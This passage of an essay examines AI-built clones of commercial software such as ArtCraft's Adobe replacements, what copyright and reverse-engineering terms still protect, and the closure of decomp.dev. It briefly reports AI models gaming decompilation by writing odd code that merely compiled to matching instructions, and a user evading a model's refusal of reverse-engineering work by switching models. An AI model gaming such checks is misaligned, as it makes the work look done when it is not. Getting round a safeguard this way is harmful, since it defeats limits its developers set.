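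Thomas first aimed to match Adobe completely within a month, a target that made the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude*. He later told Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the project's roadmap listed it as 45 percent ready for real work. The roadmap's estimate for reaching full parity was another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours, or hours of work by one coding agent. One agent working nonstop would need 96 to 171 days, but 20 agents could finish in five to nine days if they could divide the work evenly. If the estimate is roughly right, computing time is less of an obstacle than finding out what is still wrong.

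The newsletter Popular AI tried the programs in mid-October and concluded in *ArtCraft review* (2026) that they couldn't yet replace Adobe's for most professionals. PhotoCraft, the Photoshop clone, had working layers, masks and filters but didn't reliably handle complicated files in Photoshop's format. VectorCraft, the Illustrator clone, handled ordinary drawing jobs. EffectCraft and DesignCraft, which imitate After Effects and InDesign, offered many familiar commands but failed at core professional tasks.

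Thomas's team at first mostly counted how many of Photoshop's features PhotoCraft had. The 45 percent figure came later, when the team began to rate PhotoCraft's readiness separately. Popular AI illustrates the difference with a brush that can draw but still feels terrible to use. An agent can easily check whether the brush leaves a mark, but not whether an illustrator would tolerate using it all afternoon.

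These results may already be out of date, since several of the programs had new releases the day before the review. Thomas also kept adding programs. By 13 October, *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* (Harper, 2026) was describing replacements for Microsoft's programs. ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* now advertises seventeen apps, including a word processor, a spreadsheet and a presentation program, all labelled "early alpha" or "in development". McQuaid's point about maintenance applies to all of them. Thomas has asked for help and offered to pay stipends and rewards for finding bugs.

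One of the seventeen apps makes clones of other software. OpenNET's *Опубликован Craft Anything для создания клонов сайтов, приложений и игр* (2026) describes the first release of Craft Anything, which studies a website, application or game, has an agent build a copy, and lists the differences between the two. By default it works only from what an outside observer can see, such as screenshots, menus and fonts. This is stricter than Phoenix's method, in which the first team read IBM's code. A second mode drops this restriction and uses everything available, including decompiled code. In either mode, users can't copy logos, photographs or text until they confirm that they have the rights.

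### Is software copyright ending?

Glyn Moody, who writes about copyright, predicted in March that people would use AI to remake commercial programs. In Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening*, posted on 4 November, he argues that ArtCraft proves him right and that copyright protection for commercial software is effectively moot. His main reason is that AI has cut the cost of clean-room rewriting by many orders of magnitude. He doesn't think the gaps in ArtCraft's programs matter much, because the programs already reproduce some functions of leading commercial software and are presumably improving.

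Moody is right about the cost, but "moot" goes too far. Adobe relies on copyright mainly to stop people from copying Photoshop itself, which is still illegal. Copyright never protected Photoshop's functions. GIMP, a free image editor, has offered many of them since the 1990s, and Adobe has done well anyway. The expense of building a full replacement protected Adobe far more than the law did. If that expense disappears, Adobe may have to charge less, but it will still own its code.

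When Blanchard released his chardet rewrite in March, Corbet remarked that the death of copyleft could, ironically, be part of copyleft's real goal, "the end of copyright". That is only partly true, because without copyright everyone could copy every program, but companies could still keep their source code secret, and the GPL exists to make them share it. Richard Stallman, who wrote the first GPL, raised this problem in 2009, when the Swedish Pirate Party wanted to cut copyright to five years. Both free and closed programs would then have entered the public domain sooner, but only the free ones would have come with source code. AI weakens Stallman's objection somewhat, since an agent can reconstruct readable code from a program that runs on the user's computer.

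In a comment under Corbet's article, smcv preferred the term "copyright-washing" to "copyleft-washing", because whether a rewrite is derivative doesn't depend on the original's licence. smcv expected each country's answer to depend on which well-funded group could get the law changed in its favour. Volunteers are not well funded, which is one of several reasons to doubt that rewriting affects both sides equally.

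### What protects each side

| What matters to someone making a clone | A volunteer's package | A commercial program |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Public | Secret, though agents can decompile programs that users install |
| Tests | Usually public | Secret, so the cloner has to run the original and compare |
| Terms against reverse engineering | None in the standard licences | Common |
| Patents | Very rare | Common at large companies |
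| Trademark | Seldom registered | Usually registered and defended |
| Money for a lawsuit | Little or none | Plenty at Adobe, little at a small games studio |
| Users' existing work | Usually easy to move | Often stored in the seller's format or on its servers |

The terms against reverse engineering can matter more than copyright. World Programming, a small British company, wrote a program that could run scripts made for SAS, an expensive statistics package, without seeing SAS's source code. European judges ruled that copyright didn't protect SAS's functions. But in 2015 an American jury awarded SAS's maker about $26 million, which the court tripled to $79 million. World Programming had broken the terms of a licence it bought to study SAS, and the jury found that it had obtained the licence by fraud. Adobe, like most software sellers, forbids reverse engineering in its terms. Nobody seems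 to have sued Thomas so far, though Moody expects lawsuits over clones of this kind.

Programs that run only on the seller's servers are even harder to clone. Tom's Hardware's *Disgruntled software developers start ambitious open-source revolt* reports on OccupySaaS, a project to make open source versions of such services. It began with Auth0, which handles logins for other companies' websites, and Salesforce, which stores records about customers. The developers have no program to decompile, so they work from public documentation and from how the services respond to requests. Even with a perfect copy, a company leaving Salesforce would have to move years of records, and somebody would have to run the new servers and keep them secure.

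Commercial companies may also get help from AI developers. A news report that Moody quotes in Walled Culture describes new limits on cloning games with Claude Code. Users also said it was refusing reverse-engineering work when it ran on Opus 5.5, and one got around this by switching to an older model. Moody expects other AI companies to add similar bans and thinks users will move to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, that anyone can download and run. Even a ban that worked would do little for the volunteer behind datefix, because an agent can read datefix's source code and doesn't need to reverse-engineer it.

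Whether a developer is large or small may matter more than whether its software is open or closed. Koebler (2026) writes in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that small game developers regularly complain of clean-room AI clones of their games. These developers depend on sales but can't afford lawyers like Adobe's. Nolan told Koebler he kept hearing from software engineers that renting out software online was "dying as a business model".

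AI can rewrite commercial software as open source, as well as the reverse, but a free image editor doesn't compensate a volunteer who has lost credit for a date converter. The benefit goes to people who would otherwise have paid Adobe. Under the MIT licence, Adobe could even use ArtCraft's code in Photoshop.

### decomp.dev

Volunteers had been reconstructing old commercial video games as a hobby for years before ArtCraft. They were among the first to have far more AI output than they wanted.

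Their work is called matching decompilation. A game ships as machine code, which is compiled from source code that the publisher normally keeps private. A volunteer takes one function of the game, works out what it does, and writes source code for it. The volunteer then compiles the new code with the same compiler used for the original game and compares the result with the original, instruction by instruction. Suppose a function adds up the player's coins. A loop that counts from the first coin to the last gives the right total, but if the original programmer counted backwards, the compiler will probably produce different instructions and the function won't match.

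According to a description Willison quoted in December 2025, the code for a Nintendo 64 game should produce matching instructions and also look like something a developer of that era "would plausibly have written". A coding agent is very well suited to the first requirement because a computer can check every attempt, but the second needs a person's judgement.

According to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, Luke Street, known online as "encounter", developed decomp.dev. The site tracked dozens of decompilation projects and showed the percentage of each game that volunteers had matched. Moyse (2026), in *'The Community Aspect of Decompilation Has Been Broken'*, dates the site to 2024 and quotes Street's estimate that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years to decompile.

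On 15 October 2026 Street announced that the site was "sunsetting". Early that year, AI models' work had still needed a lot of human correction, partly because the models cheated by writing strange code that compiled to the right instructions. Newer models were much better, and Street accepted that they could speed up decompilation considerably with guidance and review. But Street wrote that the "community aspect" had "been broken".

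VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes the complaints. People copied unfinished projects and "finished" them with AI, sometimes against the wishes of those who had started them. Others took games that volunteers had decompiled and rushed out barely working PC versions. YouTubers and Reddit users then called these versions decompilations, although for Street the point of decompiling a game is to understand how it works. Street had meant the progress figures as encouragement, but they had become "a hollow numbers game".

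Street's announcement was narrower than Koebler's headline, which says that the community shut down because AI had made the work too easy. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports that Street switched off the main index and stopped accepting new projects but kept the pages and history of existing ones. The projects themselves can continue. Street didn't want to ban AI and said the new attention had brought in some sincere contributors. But Street runs the site alone, as a hobby, and did not want to define good decompilation and enforce that definition across hundreds of projects. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reported in November that some other decompilation communities had given up altogether.

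Nobody needed to get around a licence in this case, since Street said the projects had always been open source. The complaints are about how people behaved and why, rather than about copyright. The volunteers' legal position is also weak. VGC calls decompilations "technically legal" because they use no leaked material, but source code reconstructed to match a game's instructions looks a lot like a translation of the game. In 2021 the publisher Take-Two sued hobbyists who had done this with two *Grand Theft Auto* games.

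### Why the volunteers minded

Some players and modders are probably delighted to have finished source code, but for others, doing the work was much of the reward. In June, a developer posting as jackpriceburns described in *Show HN* taking up decompilation to work on *Star Fox Adventures*, a favourite childhood game. The developer had no experience of decompilation and hardly any of the programming language involved, and later built a free site to teach other beginners. An agent could have matched many of the same functions, but the developer would have learned much less.

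This complicates the objection that Koren's model leaves out people who program for fun. AI apparently took the fun away for some people on decomp.dev, because their fun depended on other people, and the objection assumes that this can't happen. A volunteer who spent a month on half a percent of a game could expect others to know how much work it had taken. Once someone with an AI subscription could add 20 percent over a weekend, others could no longer infer much about the work from the percentage.

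Chess is a more hopeful comparison. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, yet enormous numbers of people still play. But chess sites forbid computer help during ordinary games and work hard to catch cheats. Street, by contrast, found it impossible to keep track of which projects were mainly human work, according to Koebler.

It is uncertain how far this applies to maintainers of ordinary packages, because the evidence comes mostly from one administrator and decompilation is an unusual hobby. A decompilation project ends when 100 percent of the game is done, so somebody else can finish first and leave the volunteers nothing to do. datefix's developer may have written it because an accounts spreadsheet kept mixing up March and April, and the package still fixes that if a company clones it. The volunteers most likely to react as Street did are those who stay to learn and to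 spend time with other volunteers, and neither a stricter licence nor a payment from an AI company would give them that back.

Street never released the site's own code under an open licence and doesn't want anyone to host a copy. A coding agent could probably build a similar site in a day or two, but its progress bars would have the same problem from the start.
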